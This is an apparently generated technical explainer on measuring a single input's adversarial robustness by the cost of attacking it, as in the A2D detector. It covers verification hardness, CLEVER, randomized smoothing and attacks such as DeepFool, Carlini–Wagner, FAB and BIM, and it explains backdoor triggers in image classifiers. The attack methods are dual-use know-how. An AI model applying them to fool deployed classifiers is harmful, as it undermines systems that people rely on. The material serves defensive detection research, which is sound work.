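# Using the cost of an adversarial attack to measure how robust a single input is

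## What it means for a single input to be robust

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model's answer stays the same when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to its input. Researchers usually report it as an average for a whole model, but it also varies between inputs. A model may keep its label for one photograph under every small change, but switch labels for another after a change too faint to see. Calculating exactly how much change a single input can withstand takes a lot of computation for a large neural network. It takes less computation to attack the input and record how much effort the attack needed. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Attack as Defense* to build A2D, a detector of manipulated inputs. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended it to two other kinds of bad data in *Attack as Detection*.

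### Scores, labels and distances

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a greyscale image, the input is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one per pixel. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The model's label is the class with the highest probability (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so this is also the class with the largest logit.

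Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The classifier divides this space into regions, and all points in a region get the same label. The label changes at the decision boundary, which *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines as the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. An input's robustness is its distance from the nearest point on this boundary.

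That distance depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Suppose a change adds 0.3 to one pixel, leaves a second unchanged and subtracts 0.4 from a third.

- The L0 norm counts the altered pixels, so the size is 2.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, so the size is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so the size is 0.4.

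Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 pixels. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 under all three norms. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 has size 784 under L0, 2.8 under L2 and 0.1 under L-infinity. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three norms perfectly measures what a person would notice.

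### Local robustness and the minimal perturbation

Write f(x) for the label that the model gives to input x. In the definitions of Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, a classifier is locally robust at x with radius ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The minimal perturbation is the smallest change that breaks this:

d\*(x) = the minimum of ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).

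The model is therefore locally robust at x for every radius below d\*(x) and for no radius above it. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, call d\*(x) pointwise robustness, and Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call it the minimum adversarial distortion.

This version is untargeted, meaning that any new label counts. The targeted version measures the smallest change that makes the model output a specific label t, chosen in advance. The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances over all new labels.

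Both versions of the definition compare the label after the change with the label before it, not with the correct label, so a model can be extremely robust on an input that it misclassifies. Backdoored inputs, discussed below, are supposed to be an example.

### A linear classifier by hand

A deep network has no simple formula for d\*(x), but a linear classifier does. For example, a linear classifier might assign one of two labels to a three-pixel image. Its score is g(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. It gives one label when g(x) is positive and the other when g(x) is negative, so the boundary lies where g(x) = 0.

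Let the weights be (2, −1, 1), let b be −0.3 and let the image be (0.60, 0.50, 0.42). The score is

g(x) = 1.20 − 0.50 + 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.82.

Under the L-infinity norm, each pixel may move by up to ε. Lowering the first and third pixels and raising the second, each by the full ε, reduces the score the most, by 2ε + ε + ε = 4ε. The score reaches zero when ε = 0.82 / 4 = 0.205, which gives the image (0.395, 0.705, 0.215). The model is therefore locally robust here at a radius of 0.20 but not at 0.21.

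In general, the L-infinity distance is |g(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this rule repeatedly to linear approximations of a neural network, which lets it attack curved boundaries as well as straight ones. For other p-norms, only the divisor changes. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives it as the dual norm of the weights, which is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. L2 is its own dual, so the L2 distance in the example is 0.82 / √6, or about 0.335. Under L0 the distance is 1, because lowering the first pixel alone by 0.41 is enough.

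The example also shows why a high score does not prove robustness. Doubling all the weights and the constant doubles the score to 1.64, but it also doubles the sum of the absolute weights to 8, so the distance is still 0.205. The model's confidence in the label rises, but the label is exactly as easy to overturn. Zhao and colleagues make this objection to using the largest logit as a detection signal, because defensive distillation, a training method, can scale logits up a hundredfold without making the input any more robust.

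With more than two labels, the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring label. Suppose label A's score is 0.8 above B's and 1.0 above C's. If the absolute differences between A's and B's weights add up to 4, it takes a change of 0.2 for B's score to match A's. If the absolute differences between A's and C's weights add up to 10, a change of 0.1 is enough for C's score to match A's, so C's boundary is nearer even though C scores lower than B.

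### Robustness belongs to an input and a model together

Since d\*(x) depends on where a particular model has put its boundary, the same image can be robust under one model and fragile under another. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured how well 12 MNIST networks agreed on which images were robust. They used a verifier, a program that can prove that no change within a given radius leads to a misclassification. For each image, they searched a grid of radii for the largest safe one. The rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and the least similar pair had a correlation of 0.13 on test images. So some images tend to be easier to flip than others, but the order changes a good deal from network to network.

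Even the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, can greatly change how many inputs a verifier proves robust. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST models that differed only in their seed, stopping each at about 99.4% accuracy, and ran a verifier on the same 100 test images for each. At an L-infinity radius of 0.007, the verifier proved robustness for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation across models of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. Ten models is a small sample, and the verifier had five minutes per image, so some of the spread may come from models that are harder to verify rather than less robust, though it would take many timeouts to explain a spread that wide.

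The usual summary of a whole model's robustness is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that it labels correctly under every change up to a chosen radius. This average hides variation between inputs, and it also depends on the radius. Bosman and colleagues show that changing the radius can change which of two networks scores higher. Among training images that each network originally classified correctly, the first scored 100% at a radius of 0.012 and the second scored 93%. At 0.04, the first scored 49% and the second 66%.

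Other summaries have the same limitation. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the probability that a random input lies further than ε from the nearest error. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each input's minimal perturbation by the size of the input and take the mean. Bastani and colleagues report how often an input has an adversarial example within the radius and, for those inputs, the average distance to the nearest one. All of these help in comparing models, but a detector works with a fixed model and needs the value for each individual input. A cut-off chosen for one model may therefore not work for another, even one from the same training recipe.

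### Three ways for an input to be abnormal

Zhao and colleagues consider three kinds of abnormal input, and they arise quite differently.

An adversarial example starts as a normal input that the model classifies correctly. Without changing the model, the attacker perturbs the input slightly so that the model gives it a wrong label.

A backdoored input depends on tampering with the model. In the standard attack, someone adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images and gives those images a label of their choice. The trained model behaves normally on clean images but gives the chosen label to almost any image that carries the trigger, while the trigger has no special effect on a clean model.

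An example is mislabelled because a person labelling the dataset made a mistake or because the image was too poor to label reliably. No attacker is involved, and the image is not altered.

Keeping these apart requires three labels: the true label, which is what a careful person would say; the predicted label, which is the model's output; and the recorded label, which is what the dataset says. Zhao and colleagues show an MNIST image recorded as 0 that is plainly a 6. With the same two digits, the typical cases look like this:

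| Input | True label | Predicted label | Recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Adversarial | 6 | 0 | none needed |
| Backdoored | 6 | 0, the attacker's choice | none needed |
| Mislabelled | 6 | usually 6 | 0 |
| Ordinary model error | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart because in both, the model predicts 6 and the dataset label is 0. They differ only in the true label, which nobody has on hand.

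### The hypothesis

A2D is based on the idea that each kind of abnormal input sits at an unusual distance from the decision boundary. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to fit normal examples, which should leave normal inputs some distance inside their regions. An attacker wants the perturbation to be imperceptible, so they tend to stop just after crossing the boundary. The 2021 hypothesis was only that adversarial examples should therefore lie unusually close to the boundary.

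The 2024 version adds the opposite prediction for backdoored inputs, that they should be unusually far from the boundary. A trigger has to work on many different images, so training must associate it very strongly with the attacker's label. Small changes should therefore be unlikely to break that association.

A mislabelled example should look fragile when its robustness is measured from the recorded label, but normal when measured from the predicted label, which is usually the true one. If the model has learned the wrong label for that one image, the image probably sits in a small region surrounded by inputs that the model labels correctly. If the model already predicts a different label from the recorded one, the change needed to move the image off the recorded label is zero by definition. The same is true of an ordinary model error, so closeness to the boundary can't identify a labelling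 mistake without further evidence.

These claims describe tendencies, and normal inputs vary a lot. For 11 of their 12 networks, Bosman and colleagues found that the safe radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones. Some normal images will lie close to the boundary, and any cut-off will get some inputs wrong.

### Scoring a detector

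The true-positive rate is the share of abnormal inputs that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Suppose three adversarial examples have distances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, and three normal inputs have distances of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40. Flagging everything below 0.08 gives a true-positive rate of 2/3 and a false-positive rate of 0. Raising the cut-off to 0.25 flags the last adversarial example but also one normal input, so the rates become 1 and 1/3.

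AUROC summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random abnormal input as more suspicious than a random normal one, with ties counting as half. Here the adversarial example has the smaller distance in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For backdoored inputs, larger distances count as more suspicious instead.

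AUROC does not depend on how rare abnormal inputs are. If one input in a thousand is abnormal, a detector with a false-positive rate of 5% raises about fifty false alarms for every abnormal input.

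## Why measuring an input's robustness directly is expensive

For the linear classifier in the last section, a single division gives the minimal perturbation d\*(x). Finding it is harder for deep networks because they are linear only in pieces. Most networks in this literature use rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get p, then outputs max(p, 0). The unit is "on" when p is positive and "off" otherwise.

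For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, and the distance to the boundary is easy to calculate. But moving the input can switch units on or off, and nobody knows in advance which pattern holds at the nearest boundary point. An exact method has to account for every pattern the input could reach.

### A network with two units

Suppose the input is a single pixel x and the network has two units:

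h₁ = max(x − 0.6, 0) and h₂ = max(0.4 − x, 0).

The score is g(x) = 0.2 − 2h₁ − h₂. The network gives label A when the score is positive and label B when it is negative. At x = 0.5 both units are off and the score is 0.2, so the label is A. There are four patterns to check:

| h₁ | h₂ | Where it holds | Score | Boundary point | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | none | none |
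| on | off | above 0.6 | 0.2 − 2(x − 0.6) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| off | on | below 0.4 | 0.2 − (0.4 − x) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| on | on | nowhere | | | |

The minimal perturbation is 0.2. The score is flat around the input, so its slope there doesn't show how far away the boundary is or which way to go. Two units allow four patterns, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

### How a mixed-integer solver does the search

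Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned this search into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their verifier, MIPVerify, gives a unit a variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If the unit's sum p must lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, its output y has to satisfy

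y ≥ 0, y ≥ p, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ p − l(1 − a).

In the example, if x may move by up to 0.3, the first unit's sum x − 0.6 lies between −0.4 and 0.2. When a = 0, the third condition becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0. When a = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ p, so y must equal p. The four conditions therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, using only linear inequalities and one on-off choice. The solver then looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the label while satisfying the conditions for every unit.

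A solver rarely has to try every pattern. It usually begins by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that a computer can solve quickly. The distance this program gives can be smaller than the true minimum but never larger. The solver then picks one unit, tries it both off and on, and repeats this for other units. It can drop a branch of the search once the smallest distance in that branch exceeds the distance of an adversarial example it has already found.

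MIPVerify also removes units before the search starts. If x may move by only 0.05, both sums in the example stay negative, so both units stay off and the label cannot change. Such units are called stable and need no on-off variable. MIPVerify first checks for stability with interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value each unit can take. It uses a slower, tighter method only for units that interval arithmetic cannot prove stable.

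Verification time depends much more on the number of unstable units than on the total number of units. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 units each, at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. One had an average of 121 possibly unstable units per image and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. The network that was faster to verify was trained by minimising a provable limit on the worst-case error, and the slower one by adversarial training, which uses attacked inputs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives MIPVerify's complexity as exponential in the number of unstable units.

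Tjeng and colleagues also verified a network with 107,496 units, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of images. But this network was trained to be easy to verify, and it misclassified 73% of ordinary test images from CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

### The hardness results

Theory also suggests that direct measurement is hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. No one has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

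Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether an adversarial attack can change a given ReLU classifier's label within a given L-infinity radius of a given input is NP-complete (Theorem 3.1). They extend the result to other norms and to targeted attacks.

Half of the proof is short. The evidence for a "yes" is the adversarial example itself, and checking it means measuring its distance and running the network. The other half shows that a fast answer to this question would also solve 3SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions joined by "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. One example is

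(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c),

which is satisfied when a is true and b and c are false. The proof turns any such formula into an attack problem:

1. The input has one coordinate per variable. The starting point has every coordinate at ½, and the radius is ½, so an attacker can reach any point with coordinates between 0 and 1.
2. The network reads a coordinate above ½ as true and any other as false. It does this with a step function made of two ReLUs, (max(p, 0) − max(p − μ, 0)) / μ. This equals 0 when p is at most 0 and 1 when p is at least μ. Inputs have finite precision, so μ can be small enough that no value falls in between.
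3. Further ReLUs compute "and", "or" and "not". The network outputs label 1 if the formula is true and label 0 if it is false, except that the starting point always gets label 0.

An adversarial example then exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. For the formula above, the point (1, 0, 0) is one.

The same construction rules out a good approximation in the worst case. If the formula has a solution, an adversarial example lies very close to the starting point, because a coordinate only has to be slightly above ½ to count as true. Otherwise, there is none within the radius. Even a very rough estimate of the distance would therefore show whether the formula has a solution.

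Proving that no adversarial example exists, the complementary problem, is coNP-complete. A single adversarial example within a given radius proves that an input is not robust at that radius, but no known type of proof that an input is robust is always both short and quick to check.

If P ≠ NP, these theorems rule out a method that is fast for every network and every input. But Marro and Lombardi build their networks directly from formulas, and training might never produce such networks, so the theorems do not show that the networks people train are hard to verify. They also do not show how large a problem must be before it becomes impractical to solve. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a test set of 100 random 3SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, encoded as ReLU networks. Three of the seven competing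 verifiers solved all 100.

### What exact answers cost in practice

Marro and Lombardi needed exact distances to check those found by attacks, so they ran MIPVerify on about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR10, with nine small networks per dataset. These networks had between roughly 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. The whole process, including the attacks and test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours, or more than five years on a single core. This averages about 1.1 core-hours per combination of image and network.

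Even then, the solver could not prove that it had found the smallest distance in 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR10 cases, although Marro and Lombardi had narrowed its search by giving it the distances from the attacks as upper limits. They had also spent about four months looking for networks that were reasonably accurate but small enough for MIPVerify. Their normally trained CIFAR10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of test images correctly. By contrast, running the same attacks with faster settings took about eight hours on one desktop computer.

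Newer verifiers handle much larger networks, but they usually only check whether the model is robust at one given radius, which is an easier problem. The winner of VNN-COMP 2025, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics card to calculate bounds on each unit's values and splits units into on and off cases only where the bounds are too loose. A problem counts as solved if the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample.

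| Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Two CIFAR-100 networks (100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 64.5% of 200 |
| One TinyImageNet network (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 87.5% of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers, CIFAR10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 62.5% of 200 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | all 18 |

The time limit was 100 seconds per problem for the first three rows. The designers of those tests had removed images that a simple method could verify, so the success rate on randomly chosen images would probably be higher. The VGG16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG16, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems unsolved.

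Turning these yes-or-no answers into a distance takes repeated queries. If d\*(x) is known to lie between 0 and 0.5, ten queries that each halve the range locate it to within about 0.0005. At up to 100 seconds per query, the search could take over 16 minutes per image, and if a query times out, the result is a range instead of a number.

Verifiers also have bugs. Another test set in the competition had 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues show that the verifier NeuralSAT wrongly declared 12 of the problems safe, and CORA wrongly declared 18. A third verifier, α,β-CROWN, found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had proposed the test.

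### Lower bounds from incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier will settle every case if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier saves time by considering a larger set of outputs than the network can really produce. If no output in this larger set changes the label, the input is robust. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the network might not be able to produce that output.

Interval arithmetic on the two-unit network shows where the precision goes. If x may move by r, and r is more than 0.1, each unit can output at most r − 0.1. Interval arithmetic allows for both units reaching that maximum together, although no value of x turns both on. The lowest score it considers possible is

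0.2 − 2(r − 0.1) − (r − 0.1) = 0.5 − 3r,

which reaches zero at r = 0.167. So it certifies robustness up to 0.167, when the true distance is 0.2.

The gap can be much wider in real networks. Tjeng and colleagues compared lower bounds from several incomplete verifiers with exact distances on small, normally trained MNIST networks. Under the L-infinity norm, the best lower bound averaged less than half the exact distance. Training a network to suit a particular verifier can narrow the gap, but a detector has to work with whatever model it protects.

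### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee without looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and return the label that the network gives most often. If a single label accounts for at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, then this majority vote cannot change within an L2 radius of

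R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 0.58.

Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the method estimates a lower bound on it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the largest radius they can certify is about 3.8σ. Raising that maximum to 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

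Randomized smoothing works on large networks, but its guarantee covers the majority vote over noisy copies of the input rather than the original network's prediction. The original network could still change its label after a much smaller perturbation, so the certified radius is not a lower bound on its d\*(x).

### CLEVER

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates the distance for the original network without running an attack. It starts from a simple fact about slopes. Let the margin be the score of the current label minus the score of a competing label. If the margin is 0.2 and it can fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance, the competing label cannot catch up within a distance of 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. The maximum rate of change is called the Lipschitz constant, and dividing the margin by its true value would give a guaranteed lower bound. Calculating that constant exactly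 is also very hard for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it:

1. Choose a radius R and draw a batch of random points within R of the input. Calculate the gradient of the margin at each point and keep the size of the largest one.
2. Repeat this for many batches. Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 points, or 512,000 points in all.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution, the reverse Weibull, to the 500 maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, and the fitted position of that end is the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
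4. Divide the margin by the estimate. If the result is more than R, use R instead, because the samples say nothing about points further away.

For the untargeted distance, CLEVER does this for every competing label and takes the smallest result.

In the two-unit network with R = 0.3, the slope is 1 below 0.4, zero between 0.4 and 0.6, and −2 above 0.6. Almost every batch will include a point above 0.6, so the estimated constant is 2 and the CLEVER score is 0.1. This is half the true distance, because CLEVER assumes the network's score could fall at its steepest rate from the start, but it is flat for the first 0.1.

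Sampling 512,000 points per image means calculating at least 5.12 billion gradients to score 10,000 test images. A detector that has to check each input as it arrives needs a method that takes much less computation. Zhao and colleagues use attack cost because techniques for certifying robustness typically have a large overhead and scale badly.

CLEVER's accuracy is also disputed. Ian Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that an estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound. Gradient masking is anything in a model that makes its gradients uninformative without making the model more robust. Suppose the two-unit network first rounds x to the nearest 0.25. Any x just above 0.625 now becomes 0.75, where the score is −0.1, so the true distance falls to 0.125. But the rounded score is flat except at its jumps, and random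 points almost never land exactly on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and CLEVER returns its maximum of 0.3, more than twice the true distance.

Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that someone who knows how the model works can get around the masking. They keep the rounding when computing the score but ignore it when computing the gradient. In the example, points above 0.625 then have a slope of −2, so the CLEVER score is 0.1, safely below 0.125. This answers the objection when the evaluator knows about the masking and can replace it with something smooth. The estimate is still not a guarantee, because the samples can miss a small region where the score drops steeply.

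### Lower bounds, estimates and upper bounds

An attack can overestimate d\*(x), whereas a verifier can underestimate it. Any adversarial example the attack finds is real, so d\*(x) is at most that example's distance from x, but a closer one may exist. On the original two-unit network, without rounding, an attack that moves left from 0.5 reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.3 and misses the closer point on the right.

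| Method | Result | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.167 | lower bound: the true distance is at least this |
| CLEVER | 0.1 | estimate: could be too low or too high |
| Trying every pattern | 0.2 | exact |
| Attack that moves left | 0.3 | upper bound: the true distance is at most this |

A lower bound above ε proves that the model is locally robust at radius ε, and an upper bound below ε proves that it is not. The two bounds in the table show that the true distance is between 0.167 and 0.3. A failed attack does not prove that the model is robust, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example. For one MNIST network at a radius of 0.4, Tjeng and colleagues found that 49.0% of test images could be misclassified, but a standard gradient attack succeeded on only 39.2%.

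For a detector, the size of the error matters less than whether it is similar for every input. Marro and Lombardi point out that a method that always overestimated the distance by 10% would be as good as an exact one for many purposes, because the error would be easy to correct. A guaranteed bound can be less useful, because its error can vary between inputs. If two inputs have true distances of 0.10 and 0.14 but certified lower bounds of 0.08 and 0.06, both bounds are correct, but ranking the inputs by them gives the wrong order. Upper bounds from an attack can also give the wrong order if the attack works better on some inputs than on others.

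## How an attack is turned into a measurement

As the last section noted, a successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. If an attack on x finds an input x′ with a different label, then

d\*(x) ≤ ‖x′ − x‖.

Some attacks search for the closest x′ they can find, and their cost is the distance from x to x′. Others take small steps of a fixed size until the label changes, and their cost is the number of steps, which is the measure A2D uses.

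### Attacks that minimise distance

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to estimate robustness on networks too large for exact methods. It works from repeated linear approximations, each made at the current point. Write Zⱼ(x) for the logit of label j and y for the label at the start. The L2 version, as *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) sets it out, has three steps:

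1. For every other label j, estimate the distance to its boundary as |Zⱼ(xₖ) − Z_y(xₖ)| / ‖∇Zⱼ(xₖ) − ∇Z_y(xₖ)‖₂. Pick the label with the smallest estimate.
2. Let w = ∇Zⱼ(xₖ) − ∇Z_y(xₖ) for that label, and move to xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + w·|Zⱼ(xₖ) − Z_y(xₖ)| / ‖w‖₂².
3. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go back to step 1.

For a linear classifier, the approximation is exact. In the three-pixel example from the first section, with weights (2, −1, 1) and a score of 0.82, a single move reaches the boundary at the true L2 distance of 0.335. Implementations add a small overshoot to cross the boundary.

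*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that, for a neural network, DeepFool is a heuristic and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Suppose the input is a single pixel x and the score is 0.25 − x², so the label changes at x = 0.5. At x = 0.25, the score is 0.1875 and the slope is −0.5, so the linear approximation puts the boundary 0.375 away. DeepFool moves to x = 0.625, where the label is different, and stops. It returns a distance of 0.375, but the true distance is 0.25.

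The attack of Carlini and Wagner treats the search as an optimisation problem. For a target label t, it looks for the x′ with valid pixel values that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·h(x′), where h(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), 0).

The penalty h is zero when no label scores higher than t and positive otherwise. The constant c weights the penalty relative to the distance. In the linear example, if the score is the difference between the two logits, the best x′ for a small c has a score of 0.82 − 3c. With c = 0.1 the score is still 0.52, so the attack fails. Once c reaches about 0.273, the best x′ lies on the boundary, again at a distance of 0.335.

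On a real network, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and that it always succeeded but found worse solutions when c was above 1. They therefore chose c by a modified binary search. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library, describes the aim as finding the smallest c for which the attack works. The attack is slow because each value of c needs its own run of gradient descent. Its total running time therefore depends on the search for c as well as on the input.

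Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, pointed out that nothing in DeepFool keeps it close to the original input. Their attack, FAB, uses the same linear approximation but adds a pull towards the starting point. Let P(z) be the closest point to z that lies on the approximate boundary and has valid pixel values. Leaving out a small overshoot, the update is

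xₖ₊₁ = (1 − m)·P(xₖ) + m·P(x).

The mixing weight m is the distance from xₖ to the approximate boundary, divided by the sum of the distances from xₖ and x to that boundary. Croce and Hein cap m at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR10. If the new point has a different label from x, FAB records its distance from x, moves it a tenth of the way back towards x, and continues. After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between x and the best point for a closer label change.

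On the single-pixel example, FAB also goes to 0.625 first. It then moves back to 0.5875, makes a new linear approximation there and reaches 0.5065. One more round takes it to 0.5004. Its upper bound falls from 0.375 to 0.257 and then to 0.250.

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR10 models at five radii each. A failed attack makes a model look more robust than it is, so the lowest robust accuracy is the closest to the truth. Under L2, the average robust accuracy was 56.1% with DeepFool, 45.1% with the Carlini–Wagner attack and 35.6% with FAB. In the worst case, the robust accuracy measured with DeepFool was 91.4 percentage points higher than with the best attack.

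Even so, these attacks are far faster than the alternatives in the last section. A version of FAB with ten random restarts took 161 seconds for 1,000 MNIST images. Zhao and colleagues needed about 450 seconds to compute an untargeted CLEVER score for one MNIST image, and 1,150 seconds for one CIFAR10 image. The difference in hardware cannot explain a gap of more than a thousandfold per image.

### Attacks that take fixed steps

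The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes a single move. It uses the cross-entropy loss J(x, y) = −log p_y(x), where p_y is the model's probability for label y. The loss rises as the model becomes less confident in y, so FGSM moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases it:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x, y)).

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this with a smaller step size α:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇J(xₖ, y))).

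The clip function keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same attack, often started from a random point near x. The defender does not know the true label of an incoming input, so y is the label the model predicts.

BIM normally runs for a fixed number of steps, because an attacker may want to push the input well past the boundary. Every input would then take the same number of steps, so the count could not show which inputs are more robust. Zhao and colleagues therefore use early stopping, which ends the attack as soon as the label changes.

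In the linear example, a step of size 0.01 lowers the score by 0.04. After 20 steps the score is 0.02, and after 21 it is −0.02. An image with a starting score of 0.02 is 0.005 from the boundary and needs one step.

| L-infinity distance to the boundary | Steps of 0.01 | Steps of 0.1 | Steps of 0.01, limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.205 | 21 | 3 | never succeeds |
| 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A step count also gives an upper bound on distance. No pixel can move by more than α in a step, so a success after k steps means d\*(x) is at most kα. In the example, this bound is 0.21 with the small step and 0.3 with the large one. For this linear classifier, d\*(x) is also more than (k − 1)α, because BIM moves straight toward the boundary. If the boundary is curved, BIM may take a longer route, and the step count then gives no lower bound.

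Large steps can hide differences between inputs. At a step size of 0.1, inputs at distances 0.205 and 0.295 both take 3 steps, but at 0.01 they take 21 and 30. This happened on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, in 2021 experiments by Zhao and colleagues. BIM needed an average of 1 query to the model for adversarial examples and 4 for normal images, compared with 16 and 148 on MNIST. With so few possible values, many images must tie. Smaller steps would separate them but take more computation.

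### Choosing the detection attacks

Zhao and colleagues tried eight attacks as measuring tools. They took the first 1,000 MNIST test images that the model classified correctly, made adversarial examples from them with four attacks, and timed how long each of the eight attacks took on the normal and adversarial images. They mostly used the default settings of Foolbox, a library of attacks.

| Candidate | How it searches | Outcome |
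|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step of fixed size | similar time on every input |
| BIM, L-infinity | small steps along the sign of the gradient | kept |
| BIM, L2 | small steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length | kept |
| JSMA | brightens one pixel at a time | kept |
| Boundary attack | uses only the predicted label | kept |
| L-BFGS | minimises distance plus a classification loss | showed a difference, but slow |
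| Carlini–Wagner | minimises distance plus a penalty, with a search for c | unstable times |
| Local search | uses only the model's outputs | often failed, so many outlying times |

Carlini–Wagner is a much stronger attack than BIM, but its binary search sometimes stopped early when it reached a bottleneck, so its running time was a poor measure of the input's robustness. An attack's strength at finding close adversarial examples may therefore not make it suitable for timing.

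The four attacks that Zhao and colleagues kept cover three norms. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, works under L0. It needs a target label, so they give it the model's second most likely one. For each pixel i, JSMA calculates aᵢ, the slope of the target label's logit, and bᵢ, the summed slopes of all the other logits. Pixels with aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0 get a score of aᵢ·|bᵢ|, and the rest get zero. JSMA then raises the highest-scoring pixel to its maximum value and repeats.

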